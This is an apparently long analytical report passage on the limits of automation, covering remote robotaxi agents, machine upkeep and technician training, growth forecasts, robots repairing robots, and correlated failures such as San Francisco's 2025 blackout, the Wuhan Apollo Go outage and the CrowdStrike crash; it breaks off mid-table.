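The early halvings also bring nearly all the savings. Waymo's remote agents spend at most about 6% as much time per mile as a taxi driver would. Halving that would save up to about 3% of the original driving labor, but the tenth halving would save less than 0.01%. A company may have little financial reason to continue that far, so a few remote agents could keep their jobs long after the technology could have replaced them.

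### New tasks for people

In *Ghost Work*, Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri argue that automation keeps creating human tasks. Each advance lets companies offer something that was previously impossible, and people fill the gaps until machines can do that too. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile. Data work fits their description, since laboratories that once mostly paid people to label pictures now pay lawyers to write test problems. Gans describes a similar mechanism in the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish between machines displacing workers and the "reinstatement" of labor in new tasks.

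New tasks don't necessarily keep the total amount of human work high. Suppose machines halve the human hours per unit of output every year, and new tasks add back 1% of the original hours each year. Human hours per unit then settle at 2% of their original level, because halving 2% and adding 1% gives 2% again. Some human work would always remain, but output per human hour would be 50 times higher than before automation.

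Gray and Suri's claim is therefore a good reason to expect some human work to remain, but a weak reason not to expect large reductions. The claim also depends on the new tasks being necessary for the output. If a company adds human-written summaries to a service that worked without them, the workers who write them don't limit the original service.

### Ways around the bottleneck

A company can eliminate the need for a task by redesigning the process instead of building a machine to do the task as a person did. For example, push buttons and automatic doors made elevator operators unnecessary.

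Redesign can also remove tasks that people do better than machines. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person has to check the AI's output before a human step begins. Several consecutive AI steps need only one check at the end.

Suppose an AI succeeds 95% of the time at step A and 90% of the time at step B, and a person takes five minutes to check its work, whether it did one step or both. The person can do step B by hand in four minutes, while checking the AI's work on step B and rerunning it when it fails would take 5.6 minutes on average. But if the AI does both steps and the person checks only the final result, the whole sequence takes about 5.8 minutes, compared with 9.3 minutes if the person checks step A and then does step B. The company should therefore give step B to the AI, even though the person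 is faster at that step alone.

Demirer and colleagues found that businesses use AI for consecutive blocks of steps in a process more often than chance would produce. Their model also implies that better AI may change little for years, until it becomes reliable enough for a company to hand over a long chain of steps at once. A slow decline in human work is therefore weak evidence that the decline will stay slow. The model fits office work better than repairs, where a machine would have to carry out the physical steps.

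The finding of poor substitution also comes from past data. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that models calibrated on decades of older data may miss how AI changes the economy. In software engineering, AI increasingly resembles an additional worker, and a company can add such workers much faster than it can train people. Coey also points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, while real companies have strong incentives to direct research at whatever is holding them back. As a small example, Figure redesigned its robot's forearm, the part that failed most often.

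Checking may be harder to replace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification limits growth more than the cost of automation does. Human checks can also fail, as in the school bus incident in Austin.

People may also improve faster than the argument assumes. Google's diagnostic software already guides technicians through most repairs without an expert. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that when automation removes the most expert part of a job, more people qualify for what remains, so wages may fall and employment may rise. For a company that can't find enough technicians, this would ease the shortage even if each repair took as long as before.

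Physical work is the strongest candidate for a lasting limit on automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named for the observation that tasks easy for people, such as walking and handling objects, are often difficult for machines. It shows that human labor would persist even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task were infinitely expensive to automate. This condition is hard to meet, because a task that is merely expensive becomes worth automating once wages rise far enough. Whether the limit lasts depends largely on whether machines can learn to repair machines.

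Rapid AI progress could reduce the number of rare cases that need people, because a model that can reason about an unfamiliar situation doesn't need thousands of examples of it. Tadepalli cites estimates by METR, an AI evaluation organization, that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Progress in driving and repair may be slower because software tasks are easier to practice and check.

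In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can also accelerate even though people always do some of the research tasks, as long as their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough. Each round of progress then contributes more than the next round requires. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, which were based on recent AI progress, how efficiently AI used computing power was a tighter limit than the tasks only people could do. The model covers only research work and holds the amount of computing hardware fixed, so it doesn't include the technicians who install and repair that hardware.

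### Training technicians

A shortage of trained people can last as long as it takes to train more. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, industrial machinery mechanics usually need a year or more of on-the-job training, millwrights typically complete apprenticeships of three or four years, and elevator mechanics complete four-year apprenticeships. Someone who starts an apprenticeship when a warehouse orders its robots may finish years after the robots arrive.

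The best evidence of a technician shortage comes from data centers, many of which struggle to fill technician jobs. The evidence is weaker for warehouses. Amazon's robot technicians reportedly earn about 15% less per hour than the median US industrial mechanic. A company badly short of technicians would probably pay more, although Amazon's figure may include many recent trainees.

Faster growth could still cause a serious shortage. Suppose the number of robots doubles every two years while each robot's time between failures rises by 20% a year. The need for technicians would grow by about 18% a year, which is more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the whole mechanics' workforce to grow in a decade. That need would almost double in four years, the length of a long apprenticeship. Robots account for a small part of mechanics' work today, so warehouse operators could at first hire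 mechanics from other industries by paying more, though this would leave those industries short.

Training delays automation but does not permanently limit it. Higher pay attracts apprentices, and warehouses that need fewer pickers can train some of them, who already know the building, as technicians. If AI guidance shortened a four-year apprenticeship to one year, employers could respond to growth much faster, at least for repairs that don't require a licensed electrician.

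### Forecasts

Few forecasts cover full automation in the strict sense, which includes upkeep. Most are about economic growth or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any cognitive work. Karpathy, for example, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. But an AGI that could diagnose every fault in a warehouse would still need a person or a capable robot to replace the broken parts.

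Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 scenarios cover all tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite incomes are a sign that the model breaks down at that point, and they occur only if machines take over every essential task. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back toward the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones likewise expects large gains only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

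Others disagree in both directions. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise overall productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones scenario that Bayesian Investor had seen. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows for. In October 2026, Tadepalli found that AI research accelerated without extra computing power or researchers in 49% of his simulations, and concluded that such an acceleration was plausible but uncertain.

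Growth figures won't resolve the disagreement soon if Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario is right. In that scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks look the same for about 75 years. Changes in the share of work still done by people at individual companies would be visible much earlier, but only if the companies published their labor hours.

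## Whether machines could maintain machines

If machines could repair one another, the supply of technicians would no longer limit automation. To run without people indefinitely, they would also have to produce their own spare parts and energy. Robots in data centers have begun to try the simplest repairs. Researchers' forecasts of when machines could do the rest differ by decades.

### If everyone left

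Suppose everyone leaves an automated warehouse and an AI data center on the same day and nobody helps remotely, but the power grid, water supply and internet keep working.

Without people, a warehouse like Amazon's in Kent would stop within minutes, because its robots would be carrying shelves to stations with no pickers. If machines also did the unloading, picking, packing and loading, and only upkeep was missing, orders would keep moving until fallen items and stalled robots blocked the main routes, probably within a shift.

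After an hour without people on site, the data center would probably still be running normally, but it would be vulnerable to any disturbance that needs someone there. In 2023, a brief dip in the power supply shut down cooling units at a Microsoft Azure site in Australia. Too few people were there to restart them, so an automated system turned servers off to protect them from the heat, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*.

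Individual machines would also keep breaking. The table estimates how many would still work, using two failure rates from earlier examples. The hypothetical warehouse robots run 20 hours a day and fail once per 1,000 hours. The servers fail at the 2% to 5% a month that IBM experienced, assuming each hardware failure disables a whole server.

| Time without people | Warehouse robots still working | AI servers still working |
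|---|---|---|
| An hour | 99.9% | Nearly all |
| A week | 87% | 99% |
| A month | 55% | 95–98% |
| A year | Under 0.1% | 54–78% |

The warehouse would jam long before half its robots had failed, because a broken robot blocks the others. Most servers in the data center would last the year, so whether it kept running would depend mainly on power and cooling.

A large training run would be more fragile than the servers. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly three times in the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. At that rate, a similar run would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting a week without human intervention and a one-in-five chance of lasting a month, even with plenty of spare servers.

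What would happen to an unattended data center after the first week is mostly guesswork. Preventive maintenance in data centers can include replacing backup batteries and generators, according to *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023). Operators commonly test generators every month and replace lead-acid batteries every few years, so a month of neglect would probably do little harm. After a year, filters would be dirty, small coolant leaks would have grown, and an untested generator might not start in a power cut. Microsoft's sealed Natick data center ran for two years with nobody inside, but it was small, drew its power from shore and used the sea for cooling.

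### Closure

Closure is the share of upkeep, spare parts and energy that a system of machines can supply for itself. The idea comes from research on factories that could copy themselves on the Moon. Freitas (1981), reporting on a NASA summer study, described a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) discusses how such a factory could maintain and repair itself automatically.

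A system can have high closure in one respect and almost none in another. A warehouse where robots did every repair would need no technicians, but it would still stop when it ran out of spare parts or lost power.

A factory could make 99% of each robot by weight and still be unable to build a working one, because chips make up a tiny share of a robot's weight. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, note that making all of a system's parts is vastly harder than making nearly all of them, because chip production requires heavy, expensive equipment. Their plan for lunar industry calls for landing 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years. Chips come from Earth at first, and the machines make their own only at a late stage.

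How much the missing 1% matters depends partly on whether a stockpile can cover it. Suppose a population of robots uses 100 tons of parts a year and makes all but one ton itself. A ten-ton stockpile of the missing parts would last ten years. If the population doubles every year, its use of those parts doubles too, and the stockpile runs out much sooner:

years until the stockpile is empty = log₂(1 + stockpile ÷ first year's use)

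| Share of parts the robots make | Missing parts in the first year | Ten tons last, constant population | Ten tons last, population doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 1 year | 1 year |
| 99% | 1 ton | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 100 years | 6.7 years |
| 99.99% | 0.01 tons | 1,000 years | 10 years |

Each tenfold cut in the share of parts that the machines cannot make lets a stockpile of those parts last ten times as long if the machine population is constant, but only about three more years if it doubles every year. For the same reason, Metzger and colleagues expect a growing lunar industry to need its own chip-making machines within a few decades. The design in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) has full closure only until it uses up its "vitamins", the few supplies that arrive with the probe.

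Other essentials are hard or impossible to store. Diesel fuel deteriorates, and the judgment an engineer uses to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before can't be stored at all. If the 1% that a system can't make for itself is of this kind, the system stops the first time it needs it.

### What robots repair today

| Work | Status | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolling data centers and reading sensors | Routine | Act on what the robots find |
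| Moving server racks and tracking inventory at Meta | Routine at several sites | Move some robots between buildings |
| Swapping cables, restarting servers and reseating parts at Meta | Trials | Supervise, and do most of the work |
| Reseating and cleaning network parts at Microsoft | Prototypes in 2024 | Take over when a part fails inspection |
| Swapping batteries | Routine for some electric cars, demonstration for humanoids | Maintain the swapping equipment |
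| Repairing other robots in an orbital data center | Design only | Step in as a last resort |

Data centers increasingly want Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that patrols their sites and provides video surveillance (Fortune, 2026). Robots already in operation mostly do patrols, environmental sensing and remote assistance, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026). These robots can help detect problems sooner, but a technician still has to make the repair.

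TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, describes two dual-armed robots that have practiced cabling at Meta's Iowa campus since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. One worker estimated that a successful system could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Even its inventory robots, which are in regular use, struggle with corners and can't tell a green indicator light from a red one.

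Google has also tested robots on hard drives and other equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics (*Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*). Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues at Microsoft describe which repairs a robot can do. They built robots that handle transceivers, the plug-in parts that convert signals between a machine and a fiber-optic cable. When a network link fails, a technician usually pulls out the transceiver, waits a few seconds and puts it back. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable, then replaces them, and finally replaces the network card or switch.

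The prototypes can do the reseating and cleaning. A camera inspects the eight fibers in a cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and the whole cleaning process takes a few minutes. Physical repairs in data centers usually take days, or hours if they are urgent, so a robot already at the rack could save time even if it worked more slowly than a technician. Hong and colleagues define five levels of automation, from entirely manual work to a data center where all repairs happen without human supervision. In 2024 they were working mainly on the two levels just above manual work, and they expected full automation to take many years.

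Battery swapping is an easier task because the designer controls both the battery and its socket. The Chinese carmaker NIO operates thousands of stations where machines exchange an electric car's battery for a charged one. In 2025, the Chinese robot maker UBTech showed a humanoid robot changing its own battery. Swapping batteries restores a machine's energy supply, which is only one part of upkeep.

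The most complete plan for robots that repair robots is for data centers in orbit, where sending a technician would be extremely expensive. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes mobile robots that would bring parts to fixed arms, which could also repair the mobile robots. Joints, cameras and cables would be replaceable modules, and rails and tow points would work without power. If all this failed, a visiting spacecraft would replace the whole set of robots, and people would intervene only after that.

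The plan includes an estimate for four robots, each available 95% of the time. If any two can carry out a critical repair, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. The paper calls this optimistic because the robots share software, rails and power, so one fault could disable them all.

Repairing the repair robots adds little work. If every 1,000 hours of robot work requires two hours of repair, and the repair robots need repair at the same rate, the total rises only from 2 to 2.004 hours. Breakdowns that the robots can't fix matter much more. If repair robots with unlimited parts could fix 95% of breakdowns in the hypothetical warehouse, 69% of its robots would still work after a year without people, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 with no repairs. At a 99% repair rate, the figure would be 93%, but the fleet would still keep shrinking.

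### Equipment that robots can reach

Robots now often inspect equipment but seldom repair it. Some repairs are difficult for them because engineers designed the equipment for people. Diego Galar, a professor who writes on maintenance, argues in Maintworld's *The Last Technician* that technicians unconsciously make up for poor design by changing posture, improvising tools and feeling when a part is aligned. Galar points out that a maintainability standard updated in 2025 never specifies who does the maintenance, so the implied maintainer is a person.

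Large data centers use tens of different transceiver designs. Manufacturers have standardized the end that plugs into the machine, but the end that people grip varies in shape, color and stiffness. Technicians barely notice these differences, but Microsoft's robot has to recognize each type and hold it without disturbing nearby cables. Hong and colleagues recommend reducing this variety. They also prefer small robots built from common parts to humanoids, partly because small robots are easier to repair. They want to avoid a future in which data-center technicians simply become robot technicians.

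SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, has designed a server rack without cables. Metal bars at the back supply power, and the cooling and optical connections don't have to be plugged in by hand. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), SoftBank planned to test the rack with robots and then install it at a data center in Hokkaido due to open in the fiscal year ending March 2027. Because the deployment is only planned, it isn't yet evidence of routine robotic repair.

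Equipment designed for robots to maintain could spread fairly quickly through data centers, where operators replace servers every few years. It would spread more slowly in warehouses, where conveyors can run for 20 to 30 years, and in power stations and mines, which last even longer. Old equipment could therefore keep technicians employed long after robots can maintain new equipment.

### The case for a self-sustaining economy

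Some researchers expect machines to take over repairs and the whole supply chain behind them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more AI and robots. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human workers, and finally factories build products atom by atom. They discuss the possibility of the physical economy eventually doubling every week.

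Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates slower but still very fast growth, assuming no new technology beyond AI that can do human cognitive work. The calculation uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder treats robots and chips as goods that industry can make, like any other equipment, and calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The first doubling would take several years because today's economy has few robots.

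Binder's calculation includes the cost of spare parts, because the tables cover the replacement of worn-out equipment. But it assumes that robots can do all the hands-on work of installing the parts. Binder answers that even if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before more people were needed. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that limit after about 4.3 years. Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

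Binder also expects robots to be cheap. In the article's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does as much work per hour as a person costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but Agility's warehouse humanoid, Digit, costs about $220,000 with setup, plus $36,000 a year. If Digit worked around the clock at half a person's speed, it would take about 2.3 years to pay for itself. Mass production would lower the price, but Binder's example also depends on the robot matching a person's output.

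In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a stricter milestone, a "self-sufficient" AI population that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain the power grid and data centers, and later mine quartz, make chips and build new power plants. Besides developing an AI capable of this, companies would have to install the robots throughout the supply chain. Cotra thought this could happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

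### Where the sceptics disagree

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee discuss the reasons in detail in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

Lee's skepticism comes partly from reporting on sidewalk delivery robots. Six years ago, Starship's robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown since then, but its robots are still far from common, and Lee suspects that reliability and the human labor of maintaining them partly explain why. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wore out after a week would not be economical if it had to go back to the factory for each repair.

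The remaining human tasks are also spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. This weakens Binder's answer about workers freed from other tasks, because a former office worker in Ohio can't easily work a few hours a week at that mine.

Lee's other objection is tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on many of these skills by then because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. The objection is strongest for obscure suppliers, where few people have the knowledge and automating it is less profitable.

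The two sides differ mainly on whether AI that can do all cognitive work could soon do the rare, hands-on tasks as well. Binder believes it could, reasoning that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that robot hardware is already good enough. Cotra leans the same way, seeing today's humanoid robots as limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. Lee considers dexterity, durability and repair cost separate problems that better software won't solve. Yamakawa (2024) likewise holds that the ability to sustain oneself physically is fundamentally different from intelligence.

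Whether robots could repair other robots determines how much Lee's weekly breakdowns would matter. If a robot works 20 hours a day and needs a two-hour repair every week, the repair time equals about 1.4% of its working hours. If other robots could do the repairs, the labor would be trivial, and the main cost would be a steady supply of motors. If only people could do them, a million such robots would need 2 million hours of human work a week, or 50,000 full-time technicians.

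Existing repair robots provide some support for both views. Microsoft's team struggled most with the variety of parts and the density of cables, which complicate perception and planning. Better AI should help with both, but the team also had to build special grippers, and it wants manufacturers to change the parts. In *Toward deep automation*, published in AI Prospects, Eric Drexler avoids much of the argument about humanoids because he expects AI to design chains of simple, specialized machines. He considers tasks that need human-like adaptability less important because they are infrequent. That is reasonable for estimating output, but a system with no people has to handle the infrequent tasks too.

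Cotra also wants to track how many people it takes to sustain the current AI population, and guesses tens of millions. A falling count would show progress toward closure years before it reached zero, and also show when a small group of workers had become critical. Cotra suggests starting with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and the power industry, by listing which steps people do and which machines do. Lee expects that AI directing people through cameras and earpieces could run a society at least a decade before robots could replace those people, though it would still need tens of millions of them.

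## What happens when many machines fail at once

Operators of machines that need human support have to decide how many people to keep ready. They usually plan for ordinary days, when machines need help one at a time.

### Why normal staffing fails

The supervision ratio, the number of machines per support worker on duty, can be high on ordinary days because requests for help are usually independent. If a robotaxi gets stuck at traffic cones on one street, a car across town is no more likely to get stuck. In a correlated failure, a shared cause such as a power cut, a faulty update or a network failure makes many machines fail or request help at once.

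In the earlier example of a robotaxi fleet, 15 agents handled 1,200 requests an hour and, at 30 seconds each, could have handled 1,800. Suppose a blackout triples the requests to 3,600 for one hour. At the end of that hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait an hour. Once demand returns to normal, the agents can clear only 600 waiting requests an hour, so they need three more hours to catch up. Recovery could take longer in practice, because stuck cars block other cars, which then send requests of their own.

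*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates the size of this problem for a whole country. Its main concern is that governments could easily stop self-driving cars in an emergency by jamming their wireless links, closing roads on digital maps or putting out traffic cones. If the cars had no steering wheels, only remote operators could drive them.

Goodall assumes that all US vehicles drive themselves and that each needs five minutes of help every 397 hours of driving. Under those assumptions, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all the driving in the country. But on average, about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If a lockdown stopped them all, there would be nearly eight stopped vehicles for every operator in the country, including those off duty.

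The 397-hour figure is out of date. It comes from Waymo's 2018 rate of disengagements in California. In a disengagement, the software stops driving and a person takes over, which is different from a request for remote advice. Cruise's cars received help far more often in 2023, about every five miles, or every 15 minutes at 20 mph.

A higher request rate makes a surge easier to absorb, because the company already employs more people. If every car in a fleet asks for help at once, the time to clear the requests is:

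time to clear = normal time between one car's requests × share of time the staff are normally busy

With staff who are busy 80% of the time, a fleet with Cruise's rate would need about 12 minutes to clear a surge, and one with Goodall's rate would need about 13 days. Better software therefore reduces the staff a company needs on normal days but makes a surge last longer.

Sharing staff between cities helps when the emergency is local. If about 4,500 of Goodall's operators were on duty nationwide, they could answer 147,000 five-minute requests in under three hours. They would need 16 hours if they had to drive each car for half an hour. A faulty software update that stopped cars in every city would remove the advantage of sharing.

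In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) worked out how to staff a support center when requests arrive in batches. The batches come mainly from a technique in which one uncertain car triggers simulations of many possible situations, and several people answer them at the same time. Daw and colleagues compare the workload to a reservoir that each batch fills suddenly and the staff drain gradually.

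Independent requests partly even out, because some cars need help while others don't, but requests within a batch all arrive together. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect of batching for a workload that keeps 100 agents busy on average, with enough staff that all agents are busy at once only about 10% of the time.

| Requests arriving together | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 113 |
| 10 | 130 |
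| 50 | 165 |
| 100 | 191 |

Daw and colleagues found that, even with 2018 technology, remote support needed far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. But the batches of requests in their study arrive regularly, while a citywide blackout causes one huge batch every few years. Few companies would pay permanent staff to wait for it.

### San Francisco's blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

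According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them probably in ordinary traffic jams. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars.

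Waymo's telephone staff were overloaded too. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because canceling new rides didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

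A shortage of agents may not fully explain the backlog. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide. At 30 seconds per answer, 70 people could have handled one request from each of the 829 cars in six minutes. Either the cars sent repeated requests, the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the agents could take these requests.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents needed to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. In Fortune (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman similarly blamed how the operation was managed, not the cars' software.

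### Lost connections in Wuhan

On March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Unlike the cars in San Francisco, they apparently could not contact their remote agents. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., and that traffic officials and company staff went to the scene.

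Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped robotaxis at 100 or more. Some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours inside. The doors opened, but people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, though other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks the link between the cars and Baidu's servers probably failed (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the lost link triggered a safety rule telling the cars to stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily (2026).

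If that explanation is right, the network fault triggered a safety rule that left a hundred cars blocking roads, and extra remote agents could not have advised them. More telephone staff and field crews would still have helped. One passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and the rescue team was slow to arrive, ifeng reported in August.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on April 1 and brought it back in three districts about four months later. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that China stopped issuing autonomous driving permits nationwide within weeks, which prevented Baidu and its competitors from adding cars or entering new cities. China resumed issuing permits in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

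### Crashed computers

A much larger correlated failure affected ordinary computers on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, whose security software starts early when a Windows computer boots, sent out a new file of rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file made the software check a 21st input value when it had received only 20. The software read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position.

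CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes, according to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. Microsoft estimated that it disabled 8.5 million devices (CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*). Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. Someone had to restart each of the others in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas*).

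If each repair after the CrowdStrike outage took 15 minutes, the total was about 2.1 million hours, a year's work for more than 1,000 people. Yet over 97% of CrowdStrike's installations were running again within a week, and about 99% by July 29. Thousands of organizations had their own technical staff, who could all work at the same time, whereas a robotaxi company has only its own agents and crews.

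Delta Air Lines canceled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal on July 25, four days after most major competitors had nearly recovered, Fortune (2024) reported. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), and its chief executive put the cost at $500 million. At 15 minutes each, the resets would have taken 250 people a 40-hour week.

The resets were only part of the work. Delta had enough pilots and flight attendants, but the system that assigns them to flights took the most time and manual support to recover. The airline evidently could not match crews to planes quickly without that software.

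### The ironies of automation

All three failures forced people to do unusual work under pressure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they may be badly prepared for it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who get the hardest cases. Operators also lose the routine practice that would have taught them how to handle those cases.

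Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors will lack. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to intervene. Google's repair software follows the pattern Bainbridge described, since it sends expert technicians only the cases it has failed to solve.

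Research on other jobs partly supports Bainbridge. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

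Some skills survive lack of practice better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that their ability to scan instruments and control the plane by hand had mostly survived years of automated flying. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures. By analogy, a technician may remember how to replace a motor but no longer understand the whole system well enough to work out why a warehouse has stopped.

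Evidence on newcomers fits Bainbridge's warning about successors. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, versus 67% for those who could not.

None of these studies covers repair crews or remote agents, and the argument applies only partly to them. Waymo's agents answer requests all day, so they have plenty of practice with individual cases but much less with hundreds arriving at once. Simulated emergencies can provide some of that practice, but as Bainbridge pointed out, they can't include faults that nobody has anticipated.

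### People as a source of resilience

Relying on people is also an advantage in an emergency, because they can do things that nobody planned for. Firefighters moved robotaxis out of the way in San Francisco, and technicians revived computers that could no longer receive a fix. Microsoft's data center in Australia had too few people on site when its cooling units shut down. A company that cuts its last few support workers may save little money and lose the only people who know how to recover from a failure.

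Automation makes some other shocks easier to handle. Suppose a flu outbreak keeps 20% of staff at home. A warehouse with 1,000 workers would have to replace 200 people or lose about a fifth of its output. An automated one with 100 workers would have to replace 20, and it could postpone some scheduled maintenance for a week. Automation also helps when employers can't recruit enough workers and, for a time, during a strike.

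Small teams are also vulnerable to absences. If only one person can restart the main sorting machine, there is a 20% chance that this person is ill. If three people can do it and they fall ill independently, the chance that all are absent is 0.8%. An operator can therefore reduce the risk considerably by training two more existing employees.

Remote agents in another region can keep working when a snowstorm keeps local taxi drivers at home, but a disaster where the agents live can stop a service thousands of miles away, as happened to the shopping app Nate. Hundreds of cars with identical software may also all react to a dark traffic light in the same way, which human drivers are unlikely to do because they differ from one another.

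### Preparing for a surge

The main remedies would have had different effects in the three incidents.

| Remedy | San Francisco | Wuhan | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | Faster answers and retrievals | Faster rescues, but no advice without a connection | Faster repairs |
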